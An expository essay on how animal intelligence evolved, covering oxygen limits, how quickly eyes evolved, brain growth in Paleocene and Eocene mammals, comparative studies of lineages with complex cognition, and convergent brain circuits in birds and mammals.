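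An experiment with yeast suggests that more oxygen does not always favour larger multicellular life. Researchers grew cluster-forming yeast at 0, 27 and 72 per cent of today's oxygen level. The clusters became much larger without any oxygen and at 72 per cent, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have kept early multicellular life small. Mills and colleagues doubt that the result applies to animals. Yeast clusters rely on oxygen diffusing in, whereas the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could drive water through a colony.

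Active animals are a separate problem because the need for oxygen rises with size, movement and the amount of nervous tissue. *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*, a 2021 review, questions whether living animals that tolerate very low oxygen are a good guide to Ediacaran ones such as *Kimberella*, a possible early relative of molluscs that moved about to graze. Wang, Rahman and Zhang (2024), in *Quantifying the rise of animals during the Ediacaran–Cambrian using ichnodissimilarity*, found that early animals diversified faster in shallow seas. This would be expected if oxygen was the limit, since shallow water mixes with the air and usually holds more oxygen, but shallow seas also have more light and food.

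The environmental constraint is strongest for the earliest part of the timeline. Animals could hardly have evolved before 2.4 billion years ago, when there was almost no oxygen. Whether low oxygen still held them back between then and their first appearance depends on estimates of ancient oxygen levels that differ a hundredfold. Low oxygen probably also limited how large and active Ediacaran animals could become, although it did not stop them from burrowing.

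Oxygen explains much less of what came afterwards. Fish with image-forming eyes were swimming about 100 million years before oxygen settled near today's level, so animals did not need that much oxygen to see and swim. By 400 million years ago there was enough oxygen for people to live and light fires, but no animal lit fires until very recently. Even if low oxygen ruled out human-like animals before 400 million years ago, it accounts for less than a quarter of the time between the first known eyes and us. Mills and colleagues propose a broader model of environmental windows that also includes other changing conditions, such as temperature and nutrient supply.

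### How quickly eyes followed

The oldest trilobites, about 521 million years old, already had compound eyes, which form an image from many small lenses. Vertebrates had good eyes almost as early. *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two species of small jawless fish from about 518 million years ago, the earliest vertebrates known. The fish had an eye on each side of the head and two dark spots between them. These spots contain the same pigment bodies as the side eyes, and a regular oval structure that Lei and colleagues interpret as a lens. They conclude that all four eyes probably formed images.

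Jakob Vinther, a co-author, suggested to The New York Times (2026) that the fish benefited from a wider view because larger invertebrates hunted them. If he is right, sight already played a part when predators chased prey, little more than 25 million years after the first slender bodies appeared.

Dan-Eric Nilsson, Tom Baden and colleagues have proposed a history of vertebrate eyes in which movement comes first. In their account, a filter-feeder living half buried in the seabed about 560 million years ago had one patch of light-sensitive cells on top of its head. Some of its descendants began to swim, and the patch developed hollows on each side that helped the animals stay upright by showing where light came from. The hollows later moved to the sides of the head and became image-forming eyes, which helped the animals avoid obstacles and catch prey. Karthik Shekhar, a biologist who was not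 involved in the work, told The New York Times that "the jury is still out". The proposal also did not predict the second pair of eyes in the Chinese fish.

Whether 40 million years is a short time for an eye to evolve depends on how many generations it should take. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated this number in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. Their model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms there. Every small change sharpens the image.

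Nilsson and Pelger broke this sequence into steps that each change some length or density by 1 per cent, and needed 1,829 of them. Together they amount to a change of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million times. To find how much selection could achieve in one generation, they multiplied three quantities:

change per generation = heritability × strength of selection × variation = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

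Half of the variation between individuals is inherited, and both the selection and the variation are slight. Solving 1.00005^*n* = 80 million gives about 364,000 for *n*, the number of generations. At one generation a year, which is typical of many small sea animals, the eye would evolve in less than 400,000 years. It could evolve a hundred times in the gap between the first trails and the first known eyes.

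The estimate covers only the shape and optics of the eye, and Nilsson says "it's not precise in any way at all". The model doesn't account for the evolution of new proteins to bend light in the lens and absorb it in the retina, or for the nerve circuits that make use of an image. Chang, Abalusi and colleagues varied the model's assumptions in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* and obtained results that supported the original, but they name the missing circuits as a limitation.

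The model's assumption that selection always favours a sharper image matters more for the present question. A sharper image is useful only to an animal that can act on what it sees, and an animal that swims or crawls can do more than one fixed to a rock. The model therefore shows how fast eyes could evolve once there was a use for them, but not why that use came so late. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 separate times, which is further evidence that they were not a rare innovation.

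### Half a billion years with eyes but without human-level intelligence

Brooks expected reason to be simple once animals could move and sense well. Yet animals that could see and swim had existed for more than 500 million years before human-level intelligence appeared, more than ten times the gap between the first trails and the first known eyes. That length of time does not show how hard reasoning was to evolve, but fossil skulls can show when brains grew.

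An endocast is a natural or digital cast of the inside of a skull that records the brain's size and rough shape. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes the earliest mammals as shrew-like, with small brains. During the age of the dinosaurs, mammals evolved larger brains, a better sense of smell and the neocortex, a new outer layer of the brain that combines information from the senses and takes part in learning and reasoning. It was long unclear how mammal brains changed after an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, because good skulls from the next ten million years are rare.

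In 1973 the neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed that the first large mammals were scaled-up versions of earlier ones, with brains that only kept pace with their bodies. A later study inferred instead that relative brain size rose after the end-Cretaceous extinction, but it did not directly include fossils from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago). In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) used newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado to test both ideas. They made 34 new CT scans, half of Paleocene mammals and half of Eocene mammals (56 to 34 million years ago), and added data from earlier work. SABC News gives the totals as 28 Paleocene and 96 Eocene specimens.

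Their main measure compares each brain with the size expected for an animal of that mass, after allowing for how the species are related:

quotient = measured brain volume ÷ volume expected for the body mass

Suppose expected brain size rises with the ¾ power of body mass. A lineage that becomes 16 times heavier then needs a brain eight times larger to keep the same quotient. If its brain becomes only four times larger, the quotient halves even though the brain has grown.

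In the Paleocene, mammals' bodies and brains both grew, but bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below that of mammals from the age of the dinosaurs. Neither Jerison nor his opponents had predicted a fall. Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, independently in several groups, including the ancestors of today's rodents, primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals. Bertrand and colleagues got the same result when they changed the family tree, the estimates of body mass and the date at which placental mammals originated.

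The scans also show that in the Eocene groups that survive today, the neocortex expanded, as did a pair of lobes that help control eye movements, while the regions for smell became a smaller share of the brain. The early Paleocene mammal *Onychodectes* shows the earlier condition, with a neocortex confined to a small area on top of the brain, according to *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal Onychodectes*.

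Bertrand and colleagues argue that brains lagged behind bodies because the extinction left many vacant ways of life that mammals could exploit through size alone, and that brains grew once ecosystems had filled up and competition was stronger. Meat-eaters and omnivores were no brainier than plant-eaters in the Paleocene but overtook them in the Eocene, which fits this explanation. In *Mammals put brawn before brains to survive post-dinosaur world*, from the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences, Bertrand adds that large brains use a lot of energy and would probably have harmed early placental mammals that did not need them to find food.

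Skulls alone cannot confirm either cause, but the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence evolves easily once an animal has a good body. These mammals could already move, see and smell, yet for about ten million years they evolved larger bodies without a matching increase in brain size. The same lineages, or close relatives, later did evolve larger brains. Because several groups did so separately when conditions changed, the burden of having a larger brain explains the delay better than the need for a rare innovation does.

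Much of the Eocene growth, however, was in brain regions that handle vision, balance and eye movements. Mammals were still improving their sensorimotor control more than 450 million years after the first known eyes, so the difficulty of thinking cannot explain the whole half-billion years.

### What does not fossilise

A *Treptichnus* burrow shows that an animal probed the mud repeatedly, but not whether it remembered where it had already looked. Learning and planning leave a trace only if they change what an animal does to its surroundings, and for most of the timeline we can't recognise any such change. Swimming leaves even less behind than crawling. It is therefore difficult to say when any kind of cognition began, and a simple trail is weak evidence that the animal's cognition was simple.

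Brain size is an imperfect substitute for intelligence, and a lineage could have become much cleverer without any change that a palaeontologist would notice. Bertrand and colleagues note that living mammals with relatively large brains tend to be better at solving problems, but the number of neurons in a given volume varies and almost no fossil preserves it. If one species packs its neurons twice as densely as another, it can have twice as many neurons and an identical endocast. *From fossils to mind* points out that the brain also does not fill the skull, because fluid, membranes and blood vessels take up some of the space. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, which covers 172 fossil and living specimens, adds that changes in how the cortex is organised are rarely if ever visible on an endocast.

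Animals without skulls leave no endocasts, so the ancestors of octopuses have no comparable record. Even the largest soft-bodied fossils of the Ediacaran reveal little about their insides. In *Biomechanical analyses point to dense collagen fibre architecture in an Ediacaran frond*, Wang, Buma-at and colleagues (2026) had to infer what one such organism was made of from the way its body twisted in the current.

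Lineages that evolved an innovation and then died out are the hardest to find in the fossil record. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some predatory snails use to attack prey. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily vanish without trace over hundreds of millions of years, especially if they have no hard parts. Several soft-bodied lineages could have evolved larger brains in the Cambrian and died out because those brains needed too much energy, and the fossil record would look the same as it does now.

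## What animals with complex brains have in common

Fossils show when animals acquired eyes and legs, but they reveal very little about what those animals could learn. Researchers can also compare living animals and look for traits that the ones with complex brains share and the others lack. Coombs, a sensory biologist, and Trestman, a philosopher, compared 17 animal lineages this way in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

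They were testing an idea that Trestman published in 2013. He proposed that traits found in Cambrian fossils, such as many-faceted eyes, jointed limbs and brains with distinct parts, together let animals aim complicated movements at particular objects. The brain circuits controlling those movements, he argued, became the basis for more complex cognition. He relied largely on an informal reading of the fossils, so the idea needed a more systematic test.

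### The comparison of 17 lineages

Coombs and Trestman started from the premise that complex brains and cognition evolved in three lineages: vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods. They chose 35 traits of the body, senses, brain, movement and behaviour, and searched the scientific literature for each trait in these lineages and 14 others, from sponges to velvet worms. For each of the 595 combinations of trait and lineage, they marked the trait as present if even one species in the lineage had it. They left out traits that any of the three complex lineages lacked, such as colour vision, which they list as absent in molluscs. The three share all 35 traits by design, so the comparison could only show which of these traits the other 14 lack.

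Many of the traits, including nerve tissue, striated muscle and some kind of brain, were widespread. Eleven were less common, and the paper calls these intermediate. Nine were advanced, meaning that at most one lineage outside the three has them. Three of the nine concern behaviour: building things, returning to a fixed base such as a nest between feeding trips, and open-ended learning. The paper calls the other six pivotal.

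| Pivotal trait | Example | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| flexible limbs | the arms of an octopus | brittle stars |
| high-resolution eyes | the compound eyes of a dragonfly | segmented worms |
| layered brain structures for vision | the vertebrate retina, which they count as part of the brain | segmented worms |
| locomotion at 1 metre per second or faster | the jet propulsion of a squid | box jellyfish |
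| mobile eyes | the stalked eyes of a crab | segmented worms |
| senses for rotation in three dimensions | the semicircular canals of the human inner ear | nowhere, as far as they could find |

Five of the six pivotal traits also occur in lineages without complex cognition, but only the three lineages with it have the complete set. Brittle stars have very flexible arms, but they row themselves along at 1 or 2 centimetres per second and have no brain or image-forming eyes. Box jellyfish are fast but have only low-resolution eyes and no brain.

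The results support only part of Trestman's original idea. Flexible limbs and good eyes are on the list, but handling objects and moving in three dimensions, which he had also expected to matter, are more widespread. The three lineages differ from the rest in moving fast, guided by sharp vision. Mobility alone can't set them apart because it is even more common, since bilaterians in general inherited it.

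### How active vision links the six traits

Active vision means moving the body, head or eyes to get more visual information. It connects the six traits because each trait solves a problem that another creates.

A fast animal needs to detect obstacles from farther away than its stopping distance. If it can see 20 centimetres ahead and needs 50 to stop, it will crash. If it can see 2 metres ahead, it has 1.5 metres to spare, which at 1 metre per second gives it a second and a half to choose between stopping and turning. Coombs and Trestman argue that animals could act in advance over long distances only once they had high-resolution eyes.

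The image in an animal's eye blurs whenever the animal turns. This matters little if the image is already crude, but it is a problem for animals with sharp eyes. Vertebrates and cephalopods both have organs that detect when the head rotates and trigger an opposite eye movement, which keeps the image steady. The vision researcher Gordon Walls argued in 1962 that eye muscles first evolved to hold the eye still relative to its surroundings and were later used to follow moving objects.

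With a steady image, an animal can use its own movement to judge distance. An object directly to one side crosses the field of view at a rate of

angular speed = speed of the animal ÷ distance to the object

To an animal moving at 1 metre per second, a rock half a metre to its side sweeps past at 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, per second. A rock 5 metres away sweeps past at a tenth of that rate. Many animals depend on this difference to judge distance because their eyes face sideways and cannot compare two views of the same object.

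However, the image also moves when a current pushes the animal or when something else swims past. To distinguish these changes from those caused by the animal's own movement, the brain can use a copy of its command to the muscles to predict how the image should change, and attribute any difference to an outside cause. A brain that does this has learned something about the consequences of the animal's actions. Coombs and Trestman see this as an early step towards predicting the consequences of actions the animal has not yet taken.

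The layered structures do the first stage of visual processing. They preserve the spatial order of the image, so neighbouring cells receive light from neighbouring points and can compare it to find edges and the direction of movement. The mammalian retina has at least 15 kinds of output cell, which respond to different features. Cells also inhibit their neighbours, which suppresses the predictable parts of a scene and makes the unexpected ones stand out. Once an animal can pick out objects, it can use flexible limbs to grasp and manipulate them. Such limbs would be of little use for complicated movements without visual guidance.

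The eye researcher Dan-Eric Nilsson estimates that a high-resolution eye requires about a thousand times as much information processing as a low-resolution one, and between ten thousand and a hundred million times as much as a light sensor that forms no image. How much processing a brain must do therefore depends heavily on the animal's body. Two animals in the same rock pool can need very different brains if one of them has sharp eyes and eight arms to control.

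This is a good explanation for why such animals need a lot of visual machinery, but it is less clear why they should also become good at learning or planning, because the layered structures process much of the visual input themselves and pass on a reduced summary. Coombs and Trestman point to fruit fly experiments suggesting that animals learn faster when they control what they see than when they receive it passively. That would make active vision helpful for learning, but faster learning does not necessarily bring the ability to plan.

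### Unlimited associative learning as a marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed three levels of learning. Coombs and Trestman treated the highest as one sign of complex cognition and checked whether only their three lineages had it. The simplest level includes habituation, as when an animal stops reacting to a harmless touch. The second, limited associative learning, links one event to another, such as a smell to the arrival of food. The highest, unlimited associative learning, is a group of abilities that let an animal learn new behaviour directed at objects and goals. It is called "unlimited" because the animal can keep forming new combinations, though there are still things it cannot learn.

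Coombs and Trestman scored only vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods as having this last kind of learning. In a commentary the journal published with the study, the psychologist Björn Merker objected that there isn't enough evidence to attribute it to all three. Coombs and Trestman concede in their reply, *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (2025), that the category combines different forms of learning and memory, and that mapping each separately would have been better. They also admit that few researchers have tested the other lineages.

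This makes the cognitive side of the comparison much weaker than the anatomical side. If a well-known group of worms had flexible limbs, a published study would almost certainly have reported them, but unlimited associative learning may be unreported because nobody has looked for it. The other two behavioural markers, building things and finding the way home, are easier to observe in the wild, but they are weaker signs of complex cognition because an animal can do either by following fairly simple rules.

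### Worms with good eyes

Segmented worms, or annelids, come closest to joining the three lineages. They have all 11 intermediate traits and four of the nine advanced ones: high-resolution eyes, layered structures for vision, mobile eyes and building behaviour. No other lineage outside the three has more than one advanced trait.

Most of the worms' advanced traits are found in errant polychaetes, free-moving bristleworms that include ambush hunters. One species, *Vanadis tagensis*, has high-resolution eyes with a layered retina, but its appendages are unjointed and end in bristles. No one has reported an annelid that has flexible limbs, senses rotation in three dimensions or reaches 1 metre per second.

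These worms show that sharp vision and the tissue to process it can evolve without the other traits in the set. Whether complex cognition can too is unknown, because Coombs and Trestman found no tests of unlimited associative learning in these worms. The worms fit the hypothesis partly because they haven't been tested. A positive result would suggest that good eyes and a layered visual system are enough, without limbs or speed. If the worms failed well-designed tests, that would support the view that the combination matters.

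Annelids may also have had more of these traits in the past. Some fossil annelids from about 500 million years ago appear to have had more complex nervous systems than some of their living relatives, which suggests that nervous systems became simpler several times in later lineages. We would expect repeated losses if complex nervous systems are a net disadvantage in some ways of life, although the fossils do not show how the worms benefited from the change.

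### The sea squirt

Popular accounts of brain evolution often use the sea squirt to show that brains exist for movement. They say that it eats its own brain because it no longer needs one after it settles. A young sea squirt looks like a tiny tadpole. It swims with its tail and uses simple organs that sense light and gravity to find a place to settle. It then attaches to a surface, absorbs its tail and most of its larval nervous system, and spends the rest of its life filtering food from the water.

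The example supports a link between movement and nervous systems. An animal that has stopped swimming gains nothing from circuits for steering, which would go on using energy. But the adult grows a new cluster of nerve cells, which helps control the openings that water passes through and lets the animal contract when something disturbs it. Some animals that become more mobile also rebuild their nervous systems during metamorphosis, as caterpillars do when they turn into butterflies.

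A sea squirt larva has nothing like the brain of an octopus or a bird, so we can learn little about complex cognition from its transformation. The transformation also doesn't show that movement leads to larger brains, since salps, close relatives that swim throughout their lives, still have simple brains. Sea squirts belong to the same phylum as vertebrates, but the phylum's invertebrates don't qualify in Coombs and Trestman's scheme because they lack paired appendages, whether or not they can swim. The sea squirt shows at most that some nervous tissue is not worth keeping without movement, not how hard movement was to evolve.

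### Do the six traits lead to complex cognition?

The three lineages with all six pivotal traits are also the three with complex cognition. If the traits and complex cognition each belonged to three lineages picked independently at random from the 17, the chance of a complete match would be 1 in 680. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Coombs and Trestman decided in advance which lineages they wanted to explain and dropped every trait that any of them lacked. They then singled out the traits that were rarest elsewhere, which made a good match likely. They acknowledge that other traits could be just as distinctive and support a different explanation. One of the six is also a feature of the brain, so using it to explain the brain's complexity is partly circular.

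Every lineage in the study that has all six traits also has complex cognition. This counts against there being another very improbable step between evolving a capable body and evolving complex cognition, but there are only three such lineages. Even if a lineage with all six traits had only a 50% chance of evolving complex cognition, there would be a one in eight chance that all three did.

Marking each trait as present or absent also hides differences within a lineage. All arthropods, including barnacles, are marked as having traits found in honeybees and jumping spiders. Vertebrates are marked as having flexible limbs, although the paper dates the final change from fins to limbs to about 360 million years ago, and most fish still have only fins. The paper suggests that jaws can do some of the work of limbs in fish and birds. That is plausible, but if a jaw can replace a limb, it is harder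 to say which animals lack the full set of traits.

Comparisons between close relatives would be a better test. Snakes have lost their limbs, and many cave animals have lost their sight. If the pivotal traits help maintain complex cognition, these animals should do worse than their relatives on learning tasks suited to both groups. Such comparisons would provide many independent cases, and the relatives would share most of their other traits.

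For a finer comparison, Coombs and Trestman divided the 17 lineages into 65 classes and rated the complexity of each class's body, eyes and brain from 0 to 4. In 38 classes, or 58 per cent, all three ratings were the same. If the five levels were equally common and the ratings independent, this would happen in only 4 per cent of classes. Related classes inherit many of the same traits, so these are not 65 separate pieces of evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that bodies, eyes and brains tend to become more complex together.

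Even if the six traits are necessary for complex cognition, they did not necessarily cause the delay before human-level intelligence. Three lineages separately acquired all six, starting from nerves, muscles and shared genes that control the growth of eyes and limbs. Most of the traits existed by the end of the Cambrian.

We can therefore read the comparison in two ways. If the relevant ability is mobility in general, cognition looks like the bottleneck, because many lineages could move but very few evolved complex cognition. If it is fast movement guided by sharp vision, bodies look like the hard part, because every lineage that acquired this ability also evolved complex cognition. The second reading explains more of the differences between lineages, but only for cognition at the level the study measured. It doesn't explain why human-level intelligence took so long to evolve.

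### Eyes, brains or surroundings

Several commentators questioned whether Coombs and Trestman had found the right cause. According to Coombs and Trestman's reply, Colin Klein, Andrew Barron and Marta Halina argued that changes in how the brain is organised drove changes in behaviour and cognition, and that savings in resources best explain why the brain changed. They accept that such savings matter. For example, layers save energy by putting connected cells close together. But a layered visual centre would bring no advantage without a sharp eye to supply it with detail.

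This answer is strong for vision but weaker for memory and planning, because brain regions that support those abilities could change without any new eye or limb. The reply describes the body, sensory and brain traits as "a collective key" that makes further complexity possible in all of them, which is well short of saying that bodies came first. Evidence for a collective key doesn't show that bodies were hard to evolve and that thinking was easy to evolve afterward.

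Finke and colleagues asked why vision should be more demanding than a sense such as echolocation. Coombs and Trestman reply that they also scored hearing, smell and the ability to sense water flow, and that all of these are common outside the three lineages. Echolocation came much later, in bats and whales whose ancestors already had brains adapted for vision. Their reply explains why vision was the sense that mattered in the animals we know, but it doesn't rule out that another sense could have played the same part.

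Turner and colleagues proposed that the pivotal traits were first favoured in complex environments, where food is unevenly spread or other animals are hard to predict. The reply is sympathetic but raises the question of whether the lineages with simpler brains really lived in simpler environments. It's a fair question, since a flatworm and an octopus can live on the same reef. The reef's complexity for each animal depends on what that animal can sense and do there, so the environment is hard to treat as a separate cause.

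Wright and Clayton may have raised the most important problem when they wrote that the causal interplay between the sensorimotor system and complex cognition "remains elusive". The best answer in the reply is that layered visual structures already make simple predictions, which higher brain regions can combine with memory. Planning could have evolved from vision in this way, but the comparison of lineages doesn't show that it did.

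### Is thinking separate from controlling a body?

Barton and Barrett agree it is no coincidence that complex brains and complex movement occur in the same three lineages. But they consider sensorimotor control part of cognition, and object to treating the two as separate. If they are right, asking which was harder to evolve means comparing a whole with one of its parts.

Barton and Barrett's best evidence comes from the visual parts of the primate brain. Visual processing continues beyond V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, into later areas that researchers often assume do the thinking. V1 takes up a smaller share of the cortex in larger primate brains, so treating it as the only visual area understates how much vision contributed to their growth. Barton and Barrett cite a 2025 analysis by Meyer and colleagues, which found that V1 is about twice as large in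 humans as in macaques, while the later visual areas are about seven times as large. Since those later areas help to guide attention and movement, and not only memory and number, much of the growth that seems to have been for thinking also expanded the visual system.

The same figures could support the opposite conclusion. People do not see much more sharply than macaques, so most of the additional tissue probably does something other than sharpen vision. It may have first evolved for vision and later taken on work we would ordinarily call thinking. In that case, vision and thinking share an origin and many circuits, but thinking could still have grown much more than vision.

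Barton and Barrett also describe an experiment in which three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks. What the animals expected to happen depended partly on how opposable their thumbs were. An animal's body can therefore affect how it understands an action it is only watching. Barton and Barrett add that when people sit and think, they use some of the systems that guide and predict movement.

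Tests of planning and memory are also hard to interpret. A crow that selects a tool it will need later appears to have planned ahead, but other explanations often fit the same behaviour. Researchers have argued over such results for years without agreeing on what evidence would settle the dispute.

Even so, we can test abilities such as memory and planning without first knowing how the brain produces them. For example, an animal might watch an experimenter hide food and then have to wait either five seconds or five minutes before searching. It needs the same eyes, limbs and movements in both cases, so if it does worse after the longer wait, the difference is probably due to memory. A test of planning could likewise keep the movements the same and change how many steps ahead the animal has to look. Comparing each animal with itself avoids much of the difficulty that differences in bodies create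 when researchers compare species.

Barton and Barrett accept that the influence of things an animal can no longer perceive raises important questions, but they deny that it must involve completely separate mechanisms. They may well be right, but we can still ask when animals began to remember hidden food or plan a route, even if they did so with circuits that first evolved for seeing and moving. Similarly, speech uses the lungs and throat, which also serve breathing, yet a person can lose the ability to speak and still breathe normally, and it makes sense to ask when speech evolved.

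An endnote in Barton and Barrett's paper shows how difficult it is to do without the distinction. They explain Moravec's paradox by saying that most of life's four billion years went into evolving and refining sensorimotor mechanisms. This repeats the elapsed-time argument, including its mistake of counting the time before animals existed. They also contrast pouring a glass of water with playing chess, a contrast that only makes sense if chess depends on more than controlling a body.

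## Birds, octopuses and mammals: separate large brains and their costs

Coombs and Trestman counted all vertebrates as one lineage with complex cognition. That suits a comparison across the animal kingdom, but it hides how much vertebrates differ. Most fish, frogs and lizards move well and have small brains. The vertebrates best known for solving problems are on widely separated branches of the evolutionary tree, and many of their relatives have much smaller or simpler brains.

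| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Relatives with smaller or simpler brains |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzees; orangutans | about 7; about 15 | lemurs |
| dolphins | about 90 | hippopotamuses |
| elephants | about 90–100 | manatees |
| crows and parrots | about 320 | chickens |
| octopuses | about 570–690 | clams |

The dates for dolphins and elephants come from molecular clocks and may be too old. The order of the branches is more certain, and it suggests that large brains evolved several times separately, since a single origin would require many lineages to have lost them.

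### Five tests of problem solving

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight piece of wire and a tube with a small bucket of food at the bottom. In nine of ten valid trials she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have been applying an existing habit to a new material rather than working out what shape she needed.

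In a 2016 study by Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba, seven octopuses had to get an L-shaped box of food through a tight hole in a partition, which took some pushing as well as pulling. The experimenters then changed the box's starting position, made the partition opaque, and finally varied the position at random. All seven octopuses reached the required standard at every stage, but they slowed down after each change, as we would expect of an animal that handles the box until something works. The result is therefore better evidence of flexible learning than of planning.

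Elephants and dolphins have passed tests of cooperation. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues (2011) threaded a rope around a table of food so that it moved only if two elephants pulled both ends together. When one elephant arrived first, it learned to wait up to 45 seconds for its partner. Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues (2018) required pairs of dolphins to press two underwater buttons within a second of each other, and the dolphins succeeded even when one set off up to 20 seconds after the other. In both cases, an animal could succeed by learning that the action works only when a companion is in place, without understanding what the companion contributes. Plotnik's elephants also stopped pulling when the partner could not reach its end of the rope. This makes that simple rule a less likely explanation, but the elephants could still have been following a slightly more detailed one.

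Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) tested planning in bonobos and orangutans. The apes could take tools out of the test room and use them when they returned, and some brought back a suitable one after as long as 14 hours. But the apes had already used the tool to get food, so they might have kept it because they had come to value it, without thinking of the next day.

The tests measure different abilities, so they cannot be used to rank the animals. The animals tested also represent fewer separate origins of intelligence than there are species. Apes add little to the count because they share most of their evolutionary history with us. Dolphins, elephants and primates evolved large brains separately, but all started with the neocortex of early mammals. Parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) are close relatives and may have inherited part of their ability from one ancestor.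 A cautious count is five origins: primates, dolphins, elephants, one group of birds, and cephalopods. All five are lineages of active animals with good senses, so it seems several such lineages could evolve problem solving at this level.

### Whether birds and mammals inherited the same circuits

The case for birds would be weaker if they had inherited the relevant brain circuits from the ancestor they share with mammals, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) traces the dispute over whether they did back to the 1960s. Mammals have a neocortex with six neat layers of neurons, while birds have clusters with no obvious order. Early anatomists took this as a sign that bird behaviour was mostly reflex.

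Harvey Karten then traced the connections in one of these clusters, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a region at the top of the forebrain in all vertebrates.

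Both structures contain a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and passes them to the second, which combines information. The third sends the result to other regions. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues examined how each chain develops to find out whether the two share an origin. They injected embryos with a chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA. Neurons that form soon afterwards keep this label, so the researchers could later see where those formed on a given day had ended up.

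Neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first in the chick's ridge, whereas in the mouse's cortex they form after other neurons. The ridge also grows from a part of the pallium that in mammals produces mainly the amygdala and areas for smell. A second bird structure, the hyperpallium, grows from the same part as the neocortex but follows a third schedule, in which neurons formed on the same day go to all three positions in the chain.

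In geckos, one circuit develops in a sequence like that of the bird's ridge, but another develops more like the mammalian cortex. The experiments used only eight embryos. If the resemblance to mammals is real, the common ancestor may have had part of the mammalian developmental programme, and birds may have changed it later.

The team also compared which genes are active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that formed early in development. A program grouped the pooled cells by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, fell into groups that contained both species. Among excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, four of the six groups each consisted almost entirely of cells from one species.

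A larger atlas of cell types supports this. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that birds share most inhibitory neuron types with mammals and reptiles, and that excitatory types have stayed similar in the hippocampus but diverged elsewhere. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* explains that the comparison used hundreds of genes for each type of neuron. According to Quanta Magazine, the atlas showed that neurons from different parts of a bird embryo can mature into the same type. A third study, by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, used deep learning to search for DNA that controls when genes are active, and found some stretches that mice, chickens and humans share.

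The strength of the case for separate origins depends on what counts as inheritance. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit must also keep its way of developing. Other biologists accept similar gene activity in the adult cells as evidence of common descent, and the way a circuit develops could in principle change while the finished circuit stayed the same. The best support for the team's assumption comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The same labelling methods found that its neurons form in nearly the same order across several species, so the development of an inherited structure can stay stable for 300 million years. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that biologists still disagree about how many divisions the pallium has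 and which ones correspond. Specialists also interpret the new results differently. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better.

If the circuits did arise separately, they were probably not a rare innovation for an animal that already had a vertebrate forebrain, inhibitory neurons and the shared genetic controls. If they arose only once, they are about 320 million years old, and most animals that inherited them never became notable problem solvers. Chicks, mice and geckos all have a version of the circuit. The difference between a crow and a gecko must therefore lie mostly in how many such circuits each has, how they connect and what the rest of the brain does with them.

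### Why brain weight misleads

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability because brains differ in how tightly their neurons are packed. A crow's brain weighs about 10 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, but crows are more capable than that difference would suggest.

Counting neurons became much easier after Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005. In this method, researchers break down brain tissue until only the cell nuclei remain whole, suspend the nuclei evenly in liquid, stain those from neurons and count them in a small sample. If a whole brain yields 100 millilitres of suspension and a sample of 0.001 millilitres contains 1,000 neuronal nuclei, the brain had 1,000 × 100,000, or 100 million, neurons.

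Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used this method on 28 bird species and reported in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that a parrot or songbird typically has about twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, puts the number of neurons in the pallium at 227 million to 3.14 billion in parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds. The commentary *Bird brains* attributes the dense packing of neurons to flight, for which a heavy head is a disadvantage.

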